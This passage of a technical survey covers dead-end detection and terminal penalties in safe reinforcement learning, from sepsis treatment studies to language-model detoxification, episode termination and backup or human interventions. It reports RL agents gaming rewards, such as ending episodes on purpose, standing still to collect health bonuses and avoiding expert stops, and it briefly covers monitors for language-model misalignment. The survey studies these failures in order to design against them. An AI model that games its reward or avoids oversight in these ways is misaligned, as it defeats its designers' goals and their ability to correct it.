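Fatemi and colleagues stopped the training slightly early, so some errors remained. Thresholds of −0.7 for the death network and 0.7 for the recovery network separated most dead ends from other cells, but the recovery network wrongly marked one corner, and the test missed some dead ends in the top row. Loosening the death network's threshold to −0.2 could give an earlier warning. An ordinary cell with a dead end immediately to its right has a risk of at least 40%, so this threshold would flag it while the agent might still escape.

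### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues then studied 19,611 adults with sepsis who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Of these, 1,881 died. The records contained 44 variables, such as blood pressure and heart rate, grouped into four-hour steps. Doctors could give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The study divided each into five levels, giving 25 possible treatments.

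One network summarised each patient's history as 64 numbers, and the death and recovery networks used this summary as the state. The networks trained on 75% of the patients. The test group contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Because deaths were rare, every training batch of 64 steps included two extra final steps from patients who died, which may have made the networks overestimate the risk of death.

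The program red-flagged a treatment if its death value was below −0.25 and its recovery value was below 0.75. An estimated 25% risk of death was enough, whereas the theory defines a dead end by a risk of 100%. To value a state, the program used the median value of the 25 treatments instead of the best, since the best might be an unreliable estimate for a treatment doctors rarely gave. When a state was red-flagged, about half of its treatments looked dangerous, so its safe action set might still have contained some treatments.

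The table gives the share of patients with a red flag at different times before the end of their record, which was either discharge from intensive care or the last observation before death.

| Hours before the end | Died: treatment flagged | Died: state flagged | Survived: treatment flagged | Survived: state flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
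| 12 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 17.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The program also had a yellow flag, with thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. At 48 hours, it marked the states of another 9.7% of the patients who died and another 1.5% of the survivors. With these looser thresholds, the program flagged over four times as many of the patients who died, but raised about eight times as many false alarms among survivors. Even four hours before the end, more than half of the patients who died had neither flag.

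Fatemi and colleagues conclude that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, and MIT News repeated the figure. It corresponds to the treatments with a red flag at 24 hours. A red flag means only that the estimated risk after the treatment was high, and a very ill patient may be at high risk under any treatment. At the same hour, 10.6% of the patients who died had a flagged state, so for many of them the alternatives probably had high estimated risks too. Comparing the treatments given with the alternatives provides better evidence of harm. On average, the treatments doctors gave had clearly worse estimated values than the best five of the 25 options, but this comparison relies on estimates for treatments those patients did not receive.

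To study the timing, Fatemi and colleagues selected 151 test patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag. The estimated values began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the flag. Until then, patients who later died had looked much like those who survived. Of the 151 patients, 77 survived, so a first flag did not mean that death was unavoidable.

According to the study's introduction, the deterioration came 4 to 8 hours before the doctors' interventions. In the detailed results, however, doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors as the values began to worsen, so they may have noticed the problem before the program flagged it.

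### Flagging on the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to give earlier warnings. Their networks estimate the whole distribution of returns, and the program flags a state according to its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. With α = 0.1, these are the worst 10%. CVaR is never higher than the ordinary average, so a cap of 1 + CVaR also satisfies the security rule. They also added a training penalty that prevents the networks from overrating treatments missing from the records.

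Because the return of an episode is either −1 or 0, the effect is easy to calculate. If the probability of death is p and the network has learned the distribution perfectly, then

CVaR = −min(p/α, 1)

With α = 0.1, a 4% risk of death gives a value of −0.4, and a 10% risk gives −1. A patient with a 90% chance of survival therefore gets the same value as one who is certain to die. This may be acceptable for an early warning, but it makes the value unsuitable for identifying states with no safe action.

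Over 10,000 runs in LifeGate of two policies that headed into the dead-end region, Killian and colleagues' new method warned three steps earlier on average than the original method. Part of this lead comes from a more sensitive threshold. By the formula, the new method's threshold of −0.5 with α = 0.1 corresponds to a 5% risk, and the original method's threshold of −0.15 corresponds to a 15% risk.

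They then tested both methods on 6,188 patients with sepsis, 836 of whom died, using hourly steps. The new method raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average, but it also flagged survivors earlier by a similar margin, so the earlier flags alone do not show that it was better at recognising patients who would die.

A fairer comparison measures, across many thresholds, how well each method separates patients who died from survivors. The usual score, the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect separation.

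| | Average outcome | Distribution of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| With the penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

The new method was clearly better, but the penalty alone accounted for most of the improvement. The patients came from the same Boston hospital as those in the first study, and the years overlapped, so the result does not show that the method would work elsewhere.

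### Why a flagged patient might have survived

Neither study establishes that death was unavoidable for the patients it flagged. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as exact dead ends, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments.

Past records can't show whether an untried treatment would have worked. If doctors gave 24 of the 25 treatments to patients in a certain state and all of them died, the records would look the same whether the last treatment was useless or a cure. The network has to estimate its value from other states. Even a treatment that doctors did try may have too few cases to judge it by. If 20 patients received it and all died, the true survival rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

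Doctors also choose treatments for reasons that may not be in the records. Suppose 100 patients look identical on paper, but 50 are sicker and have an 80% risk of death, while the other 50 have a 20% risk. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, and they give a high dose of a drug to 40 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others. If the dose has no effect, 34 of the 50 patients who receive it will die, compared with 16 of the 50 who don't. The network would learn risks of 68% and 32%, and the security rule would limit the probability of choosing a harmless treatment to 32%.

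Some deaths also follow a decision to stop treatment. The sepsis study counted patients whose doctors withdrew life support, and the notes for several flagged patients mention a move to comfort care. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain condition, nearly all of those patients will die, and the network will learn that the condition is hopeless. The doctors may well be right, but researchers can't confirm that from the records.

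Nobody can return a patient to an earlier state and try another treatment, so the studies could count a flag as a false alarm only if the patient survived. If a flagged patient died but another treatment would have saved them, the study counted the flag as correct. The false alarm rates of 0.1% to 0.3% for states are therefore rates among survivors, and the share of flagged patients whom doctors could have saved is unknown.

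Recent medical work has focused on using records better. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies often used procedures that could overfit the data and evaluate policies inaccurately. They propose a standard procedure and demonstrate it on the treatment of breathless patients, again using past records from a single centre. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) recommends reporting a range instead of a single number when a comparison depends on treatments the data do not cover. It also warns that scores on such benchmarks "are not clinical evidence".

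These detectors are therefore better suited to alerting a doctor than to ending episodes. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use theirs to deny a patient treatment. If a simulator ended episodes whenever these detectors raised a flag, it would score patients as dead when they could still recover.

### Dead ends in generated text

Language models write text in small pieces called tokens. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, dead-end discovery can identify text that is likely to end badly. Researchers used this idea in rectification, a method that makes language models less likely to produce toxic text. Because few texts are certain to become toxic, the researchers defined a "β-dead-end" as a state from which the finished text will be toxic with probability at least β. A small network learns the value of each possible next token from a reward of −1 for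 toxic text. The method then caps each token's probability at one plus its value.

The network learns its values from the tokens that appear in its training data rather than from the best possible continuation. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, some untried token nearly always has a value close to 0, so using the best continuation would make nearly every state look safe. The learned values instead describe how the text would usually continue, which makes the caps tighter than necessary, but the security rule still holds.

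The researchers tested rectification on GPT-2, an early language model, with prompts that tended to produce toxic text. An automatic scorer checked 25 continuations of each prompt. At least one continuation was toxic for 83.2% of the prompts without rectification, and for 18.5% with a strong setting. People also compared rectification with another detoxification method on 150 difficult prompts. They judged rectification's text less toxic in 26.6% of comparisons, more toxic in 15.3%, and no different in the rest. Stronger settings made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and an extreme setting could rule out every token, leaving the safe action set empty.

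Later work on language models uses similar calculations. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) learns a reachability value from a model's internal representation of the text and uses it to monitor and steer the output. The value assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token, so it can flag text that would have stayed harmless if the model had chosen a different token.

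*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) calculates the chance of harmful output exactly, but only for a limited number of tokens ahead and a limited set of choices at each step. It labels the end of every continuation as harmful or harmless, then works backwards, averaging the results at each step, weighted by the model's token probabilities. To find states with no safe action, the calculation would have to take the lowest chance of harm at each step instead of the average. The number of continuations grows quickly, reaching nearly 10 million with five choices at each of ten steps.

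Researchers can restart a language model partway through a failed attempt to test whether the failure was still avoidable, which they can't do with a patient. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) did this for 131 mathematics questions. It cut off wrong answers at points from 10% to 90% of their length and had models continue 32 times from each point. Any correct continuation shows that the failure was still avoidable at that point. Training on these partial failures made models better at recovering from them.

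*Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a predictor on complete and partial runs of language-model agents, and stopped a run early when the predictor was confident of success or failure. On two benchmarks, a 90% confidence threshold stopped 45% and 37% of runs early and saved 20% and 16% of the generation steps. The predictions for the stopped runs were right 84% and 90% of the time. On a clinical benchmark, AgentClinic, the predictions were close to chance at every threshold. The predictor was also less confident there, and an 80% threshold stopped only a quarter of the runs, compared with 69% and 56% on the other two benchmarks.

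## Ending the episode and setting the penalty

Once a detector can find states with no safe action, the training program can end an episode when the agent reaches one and give the episode a fixed score. This changes the problem the agent is solving. The score has to be low enough that the best behaviour in the changed problem is also the best safe behaviour in the original one. A score much lower than that makes learning harder.

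### The altered decision process

In the altered decision process, states inside the viability kernel work as before. Every other state leads to an absorbing end state, which the agent can't leave. Its fixed value, v_end, is the terminal penalty.

Thomas and colleagues use a similar construction in which only the harm states are absorbing. An agent that reaches one receives −C at every step from then on, which adds up to −C/(1 − γ). Early ending assigns this value as soon as harm becomes unavoidable. In outline, a learner that estimates the value Q of each action works like this:

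```
repeat at every step:
    choose action a in state s
    observe the reward r and the next state s2
    if s2 is a harm state, or the detector finds no safe action in s2:
        target = r + γ * v_end
        end the episode as a termination
    else:
        target = r + γ * (highest Q(s2, b) over all actions b)
        if time has run out, end the episode as a truncation
    move Q(s, a) towards target
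```

Whether an episode is terminated or truncated affects what the agent learns. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Gymnasium* with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent may cross it while heading for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash can happen. If the finish line only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued.

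If a program codes an early ending as a truncation, the learner adds its own estimate of the flagged state's value, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for time limits. But the agent never acts from a flagged state, so no experience corrects that estimate. A neural network would base the estimate on similar states, and a car that is just too close to a wall to stop looks much like one that still has room. The agent could therefore learn to value the flagged state highly, even though it can no longer avoid harm from there.

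Coding the ending as a termination is not enough by itself, because most software then assumes a future value of 0. *ReBound* (2026), which trains cars to drive fast, gives the usual target:

target = r + γ(1 − c) × (highest Q in the next state)

Here c is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, so after a collision only the last reward remains. A designer who uses such software has to add γ × v_end to that reward and check that the software does not then clip large rewards. *ESPO* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. When its stopping rule classifies an answer as failed, the program stops generating text, gives the last step a fixed failure reward and adds no estimate of future value.

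Termination is the wrong choice when the end of an episode does not represent harm. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can stop a robot during training. When the program coded these stops as terminations, the robot learned to avoid them above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The stops carried no penalty, but losing all future reward had the same effect as one. The program therefore codes the stops as truncations.

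### Why the best policy stays the same

Suppose that outcomes are predictable, the detector is exact and all harms count alike. Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, and consider an agent in the kernel that is about to take an unsafe action. It receives at most r_max, and then the episode ends, so its return is at most r_max + γ × v_end. If it instead stays in the kernel forever, it receives at least r_min at every step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Leaving the kernel is therefore always worse if

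r_max + γ × v_end < r_min/(1 − γ)

When this condition holds, replacing the unsafe action with a safe one improves any policy that leaves the kernel, so the best policy never leaves it. Ending episodes early changes nothing inside the kernel, so a policy that stays there has the same return in the original and altered processes. The best policy in the altered process is therefore also the best policy that avoids harm in the original one.

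With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, v_end must be below −1.01. The braking car shows why 0 would be too high. Suppose its reward at each step is its speed divided by 5, and it is parked at distance 1 from the wall. Staying parked earns nothing, while moving forward earns 0.2 and causes a collision, so if v_end were 0, the best policy would be to drive into the wall.

Outside the kernel, the agent can no longer prevent harm. If all harms count alike, as assumed, it can't make the harm less serious either, so it misses nothing useful when the episode ends. But if a slow collision is better than a fast one, ending the episode keeps the agent from learning to brake when it can't avoid a collision.

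### What detector errors change

A false alarm removes a safe state from the altered process. The best policy in that process avoids the flagged state and so loses any reward that lay beyond it.

A wrongly flagged state can also make the agent act badly in other states. Suppose the detector wrongly flags (4, 3), which the car reaches by braking from (7, 4). Braking was the only safe action at (7, 4), so all three actions there now end the episode with the same penalty. The agent therefore prefers the action with the highest immediate reward, which is to accelerate. It will usually learn to avoid (7, 4), but if it ever starts there or slips into it, it will crash when it could have stopped.

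*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) measured how false alarms affect language models that gather information over several turns. It took complete attempts by a trained model, each up to 10 turns long, and cut off a random selection of them at turn 3. The more attempts it cut off, the lower the estimated benefit of the model's early exploratory actions. Training on those estimates would discourage useful exploration.

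If the detector misses (6, 4), every action leads to another doomed state, which the detector can still detect. The original result still holds if harm states also end the episode with value v_end and v_end is low enough to make up for the longest possible delay. For the car with speeds up to 5 and rewards between 0 and 1, a v_end of −5.2 is low enough even if the detector misses every doomed state.

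### How the penalty grows with the delay

Thomas and colleagues derive the penalty for a general delay. Suppose harm arrives H steps after the agent takes an unsafe action. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps and then receives −C forever, for a return of

( r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ) / (1 − γ)

Staying safe earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe action is worse if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

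With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| H | C must exceed | Terminal value must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −1.01 |
| 10 | 0.11 | −10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | −173 |
| 500 | 151 | −15,120 |

When the episode ends early, the agent reaches the end state immediately after its unsafe action, so H is 1 no matter how long the real harm would have taken. The condition is then the same as in the proof above.

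C is a penalty per step, whereas the terminal penalty is applied once and is 1/(1 − γ) times as large. Using 1.73 as the terminal penalty instead of 173 would make it 100 times too small.

The published proof also has an off-by-one error. Thomas and colleagues assume that harm occurs within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state, but in the proof they count H from the previous state, where the agent takes the unsafe action. If T is the maximum number of steps from entry to harm, the correct exponent is T + 1. The difference is small when γ is close to 1. For T = 10 and γ = 0.99, the correction raises the minimum C from 0.106 to 0.117.

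### Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization

Thomas and colleagues use this bound in an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). After each real episode, it does the following:

1. Retrain a group of neural networks that predict the next state and reward.
2. Recalculate C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
3. Start from states the agent has really visited and simulate 10 steps ahead with the learned models.
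4. Train the agent on a mixture of real and simulated steps, giving every harm state the value −C/(1 − γ).

The agent can learn from simulated falls instead of real ones. SMBPO ends simulated episodes when harm occurs rather than when it becomes unavoidable, so its penalty has to account for the delay between the two.

The safety proof assumes that the models produce a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst state in the set. Under these assumptions, if any action has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the highest-valued action is safe. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the models instead, because planning for the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. The guarantee therefore does not cover the algorithm they tested.

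They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Harm meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. In the other three tasks, they removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward did not already encode safety. Over five runs per method, SMBPO matched or beat Recovery RL and three other methods on return, with far fewer violations.

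Those four methods do not learn a model of the system, so some of SMBPO's advantage may come from needing less real experience. The comparison with MBPO, the same algorithm with C = 0, is better evidence of the penalty's effect, because MBPO learned about as quickly but caused more violations. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning.

### Safe value functions

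Massiani and colleagues also prove that a finite penalty is enough. They use a single penalty p, which the agent pays on reaching a harm state. A value function is "safe" if every policy that is best under it avoids harm whenever possible and is also the best of all the policies that do so. Their Theorem 2 applies when outcomes are predictable and harm follows within T steps of leaving the kernel. In that case, any penalty above the following threshold gives a safe value function:

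p* = (1/γ^T) × [ R_out(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_unsafe − R_safe)/γ − V_low ]

R_out is the highest reward available outside the kernel. R_unsafe is the highest reward for an unsafe action, R_safe is the lowest reward for a safe one, and V_low is the lowest value in the kernel for an agent that must stay safe. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 99, the threshold is at most 174. Thomas and colleagues' bound gives 173 for H = 100. The difference is one extra reward, which Massiani and colleagues let the agent collect in the harm state.

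One example from Massiani and colleagues is a robot on a shelf. It receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but +1 per unit of time while falling off the edge, so the reward favors falling. In their standard setting, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 295 if it takes five. A penalty at the edge would need to exceed only 0.99. They conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, penalizing the earlier one is better, which is a theoretical argument for ending episodes early.

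The required penalty also depends on where the designer places the rewards, as they show with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range:

| Reward | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit, 0 elsewhere | any amount above 0 |
| 1 near the target height, whatever the speed | 111 |
| Costs for high speed and for using the thruster | 136 |

The second reward function rewards the satellite for passing the target height even when it is moving too fast to avoid disaster. The third makes some safe states look worse than states where disaster is already unavoidable. The penalties are large partly because γ is only 0.6 in this example, so a penalty's effect shrinks quickly the longer it is delayed.

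In theory, any penalty above the threshold works equally well, but the proof requires exact values. A neural network can't keep the values inside and outside the kernel completely separate, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in that case.

### Learning the smallest sufficient penalty

Very large penalties cause practical problems. If the terminal value is −15,120 and ordinary values lie between 0 and 100, a 1% error in the terminal value is larger than the whole ordinary range. A network trained on both may fail to learn which safe actions are better. A single bad experience can also make an agent too cautious to explore.

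Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that minimises the chance of harm. They study tasks without discounting in which the agent must eventually reach some ending, safe or unsafe. Their "Minmax penalty" sets the reward for an unsafe ending to

(r_min − r_max) × D / K

or to r_min if that is lower. D, the diameter, is the longest average time that any policy can take to reach an ending. K, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. If a careful policy reduces the chance of harm by only 10 percentage points, the penalty has to be ten times as large to make the same detour worthwhile. The formal definition of K takes the smallest difference between any two policies. It has to leave out policies that are equally safe, since otherwise K would be 0 whenever two routes carried the same risk.

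Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward lower than the Minmax penalty makes the best policy as safe as possible. Their claim that any higher reward makes it unsafe, whatever the other rewards are, is too strong. If each step gives a reward of -0.01 and the goal gives 1, an agent two steps from the goal will avoid nearby lava without any extra penalty. The Minmax penalty is therefore a safe choice for many reward functions, but a particular task may need a much smaller penalty.

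D and K are hard to measure, so the algorithm estimates the penalty during training. It records the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, and uses the lowest minus the highest as the reward for an unsafe ending. The penalty can grow larger than necessary, because a state from which harm is certain takes on roughly the value of the penalty, which lowers the recorded minimum and makes the next penalty larger. Ending episodes early should slow this growth, because the agent never acts from such states.

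In a small grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5 with a learned penalty. Small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the agent slipped more often, the algorithm learned a larger penalty.

They then tested a simulated robot that had to reach goals among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than an ordinary algorithm or two constrained ones with a cost limit of 0. It also gave lower returns, and the robot took very cautious routes. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as a method that works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

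### When some risk remains

A terminal value of −1.01 is low enough when the agent can choose between certain safety and certain harm. It is far too high when the agent has to weigh risks. Suppose parking is worth 0, and setting off is worth 100 unless the car immediately slips into a state with no safe action. If the chance of slipping is q, the best policy is to set off whenever

(1 − q) × 100 + q × v_end > 0

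| Terminal value | Highest risk at which the agent sets off |
|---|---|
| −1.01 | 99% |
| −173 | 37% |
| −9,900 | 1% |
| −15,120 | 0.7% |

The terminal value therefore determines how much extra reward it takes for the agent to accept a given risk. It does not limit the risk, because the agent will accept more if the reward is higher. When outcomes are random, the designer has to consider this tradeoff when choosing the terminal value, even if episodes end early.

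Massiani and colleagues prove that no penalty can reliably enforce a non-zero risk limit. In their counterexample, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or take an action that gives a reward of 1 but leads to failure. The risk limit allows it to choose the second action with a probability of 10%. If the penalty is below 10, the best policy always chooses failure, and if it is above 10, the best policy never does. At exactly 10, every probability gives the same return, so the agent might settle on 10% or might fail every time. A designer who wants to allow a set amount of risk needs a separate constraint, such as a CMDP or a risk budget.

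An extension that Thomas and colleagues sketch for random outcomes has a similar problem. They look for a C that makes any action with a risk below p more attractive than any action with a risk of p or more. They assume that the riskier actions cause harm within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, their derivation requires

C(qγ^H − p) > 1 − qγ^H

They also note that q cannot exceed p. The left side of the condition is therefore never positive, and no penalty can meet the condition because the right side is always positive. Two actions with risks just above and just below p are almost equally dangerous, so a modest difference in reward can outweigh the difference in risk.

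The learning algorithm can also add risk. SMBPO builds on soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, so the agent gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty removes this risk completely, but a large enough one makes the probability of each unsafe action arbitrarily small. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the agent's most likely action is always safe, so the designer can have the trained agent always take its most likely action. A larger bonus raises this threshold.

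### When the agent wants the episode to end

If the terminal value is too high, the agent may learn to end episodes early on purpose. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, to encourage the agent to finish quickly, and an early ending gives 0. With γ = 0.99, an agent that carries on forever has a return of −100, so it does better by heading straight for a state with no safe action. The terminal value has to be below −100 to prevent this. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps has a return of about −18, but early in training the agent has not yet found the goal, so ending the episode gives it a higher return than carrying on.

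The condition in the proof gives the limit for other rewards, again with γ = 0.99:

| Reward at each step | Terminal value must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 99 |
| 0 to 1 | −1.01 |
| always −1 | −100 |
| −1 to 0 | −101 |

The default of 0 is therefore safe in the first case and dangerous in the last two. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* warns that assuming a value of 0 after a failure can make the failure look attractive. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give an example in which each step gives a reward of -1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe ending is one step away. Without an extra penalty, the best policy goes directly to the unsafe ending.

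Benchmarks score the last step differently. Among the three cases listed in *SafeExplorer* (2026), the cheetah task subtracts 1, a task with a four-legged robot called Go1 gives 0, and the ant task still gives its bonus of 1 for being healthy on the step when the ant fails. The ant would gain little by failing early, because staying upright would earn it the same bonus at every later step. If a designer removed the bonus and kept the penalties for moving, failing early could earn more reward in total.

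The problem also affects smaller penalties, such as those for using too much power or moving jerkily. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes it in a method that treats each violation as a partial ending and scales down the reward accordingly. This scaling also shrinks penalties, so a robot that breaks a safety rule is penalized less for wasting power, or not at all in the extreme case. The solution is to make every reward zero or positive, for example by rewarding smooth movement instead of penalizing jerky movement, so that an ending can only reduce the return.

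Positive rewards can create the opposite incentive, because an agent rewarded at every step may prefer surviving to finishing the task. In *Viability of Future Actions*, some agents trained to hop forward learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying healthy. A designer can avoid this by keeping the per-step penalty that encourages speed and setting the terminal value below the return from incurring that penalty forever.

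## Responding when no safe action is left outside a simulator

When a simulated car reaches a state with no safe action, the training program can end the episode and return the car to a starting position before it hits anything. With a real car, the program can end the episode at (6, 4) and give the learner its terminal penalty, but the car will keep moving and hit the wall within three steps. Outside a simulator, ending the episode by itself changes only what the agent learns. To prevent harm, it must also trigger an intervention beyond the agent's own actions, such as a reset, an emergency stop or help from a person.

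### Which actions count

If outside help is available, harm can be unavoidable for the agent but avoidable for the system as a whole. Suppose the braking car also has an emergency brake that lowers its speed by 2 per step, and the agent can't operate it. At speed 4:

| Distance to the wall | Agent's own safe action set | Can the emergency brake prevent a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | not empty | yes |
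| 3 to 6 | empty | yes |
| 1 or 2 | empty | no |

To decide when to trigger the emergency brake, the designer has to include the brake in the calculation. The calculation shows that the brake must act by distance 3.

The right action set for deciding the terminal penalty depends on whether the car will keep its emergency brake after training. If it won't, the set should include only the agent's own actions, and reaching distance 6 is as bad as a crash. If it will, and a hard stop does no damage, scoring distance 6 as a crash overstates the harm, and a small penalty for the inconvenience would be more accurate.

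An emergency stop is not safe in every system. Cutting the power makes a drone fall and leaves a car coasting. The designer therefore has to choose a response that suits the system:

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Override the agent while a safe action remains | A check on every proposed action, and a safe replacement | The check misses a danger, or a disturbance removes the last safe action |
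| Hand over to a backup controller | A controller that is safe from the states where it takes over | It takes over too late, or in a situation it can't handle |
| Call a person | Someone watching, with time to react | The person reacts late or makes the wrong correction, and the labour is expensive |
| Reduce the damage | A measure of damage, and practice in states where harm is certain | A false alarm interrupts a system that would have recovered |

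Once the safe action set is empty, an override comes too late to prevent the harm, even with Tempestpy's fallback to the least risky actions. On a real system, an override one step earlier may also be too late. If the car's brakes respond one step after the command, then at speed 4 it covers 4 units before it begins to slow down and another 6 while stopping, so the override has to begin at distance 11 instead of 7.

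### SAILR: a backup policy acts while the learner's record ends

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) combines an override with an early ending. In its method, SAILR, a backup policy takes control when the agent proposes a dangerous action. The agent's record of the episode ends there with a penalty, so the agent learns as if it had failed, even if the backup policy prevented any harm.

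Let Q(s, a) be the estimated chance of harm if the agent takes action a and the backup policy acts from then on. Q(s, backup) is the estimate if the backup policy acts immediately. The backup policy takes over when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η

where η is a small threshold. Both estimates discount later harm. For the car, take full braking as the backup policy, with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01. At (7, 4), holding the speed leads to a crash and braking doesn't. The difference is about 0.98, so the brakes take over. At (6, 4), the car crashes either way. Holding the speed only brings the crash forward by one step, which makes a difference of just under 0.01, so there is no override. Wagener and colleagues argue that a limit on the absolute risk, as in Recovery RL and Leave No Trace, can be too conservative in states where the backup policy is of no use.

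Under this rule, the agent always has at least one action that avoids an override, because its least risky action is never riskier than the backup policy. An overridden action earns the penalty and nothing afterwards, while an agent that avoids overrides earns at least 0 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any negative penalty therefore makes the best policy avoid every override, so the size of the penalty matters less than it did for early ending. Wagener and colleagues use −1. Under a different rule, every action in some states might trigger an override, and earlier rewards could make it worthwhile to reach those states despite the penalty.

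If the backup is something the agent can't operate, such as a kill switch, the designer has to check this condition separately. The emergency brake would violate the condition if it acted as late as possible. The car could hold its speed at (8, 4) and reach (4, 4), where the emergency brake still works but every ordinary action would trigger it. The designer can avoid this by making the brake act earlier, whenever the agent chooses an action that would leave the agent's own safe action set empty.

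The guarantee covers the trained policy when it runs without the backup:

- return lost ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε
- chance of harm ≤ Q(start, backup) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy, such as the best safe policy, would trigger an override. ε is how far the trained policy falls short of the best return in the altered problem, and σ allows for errors in Q. If Q is accurate and ε is small, the trained policy is almost as safe as the backup policy.

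The bound is useful only when σ, η and ε are very small. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.01 adds 1 to the limit on the chance of harm, which makes the limit meaningless. σ and η must sum to at most 0.0001 to add no more than one percentage point. Because ε is measured in units of return, which can reach 100, a policy within 1% of the highest possible return might still have no guarantee.

The experiments are more encouraging. Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with three constrained methods on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point robot earned reward for circling at high speed but had to stay in a region smaller than the circle. SAILR did better than all three on return, episode length and violations. In the second, a two-legged "cheetah" had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR caused far fewer violations in training than the other methods, and its trained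 policies performed about as well as CPO's.

One version for the cheetah used a simple height rule to decide when to intervene. It had no violations in training, but its trained policies were consistently unsafe without the backup. A safe training record is therefore weak evidence that the agent itself has learned to be safe. Wagener and colleagues think the rule sometimes intervened when the agent had no acceptable action left. Versions that looked several steps ahead produced safe policies.

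### Calling a person

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame while an agent learned an Atari game, and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over. Agents then learned Pong and Space Invaders without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the network reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

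Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour as

total time = time per frame × frames per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and the network needed 120 examples, so collecting them took about four and a half hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to find every ledge they could fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

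The experiments also covered only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues deliberately left out cases such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. To block that mistake, the person would have to recognise a state with no safe action long before anything looked wrong.

Large penalties without blocking did not stop agents from causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. When Saunders and colleagues stopped the learning and had the agent always take its most likely action, it attempted no more catastrophic actions.

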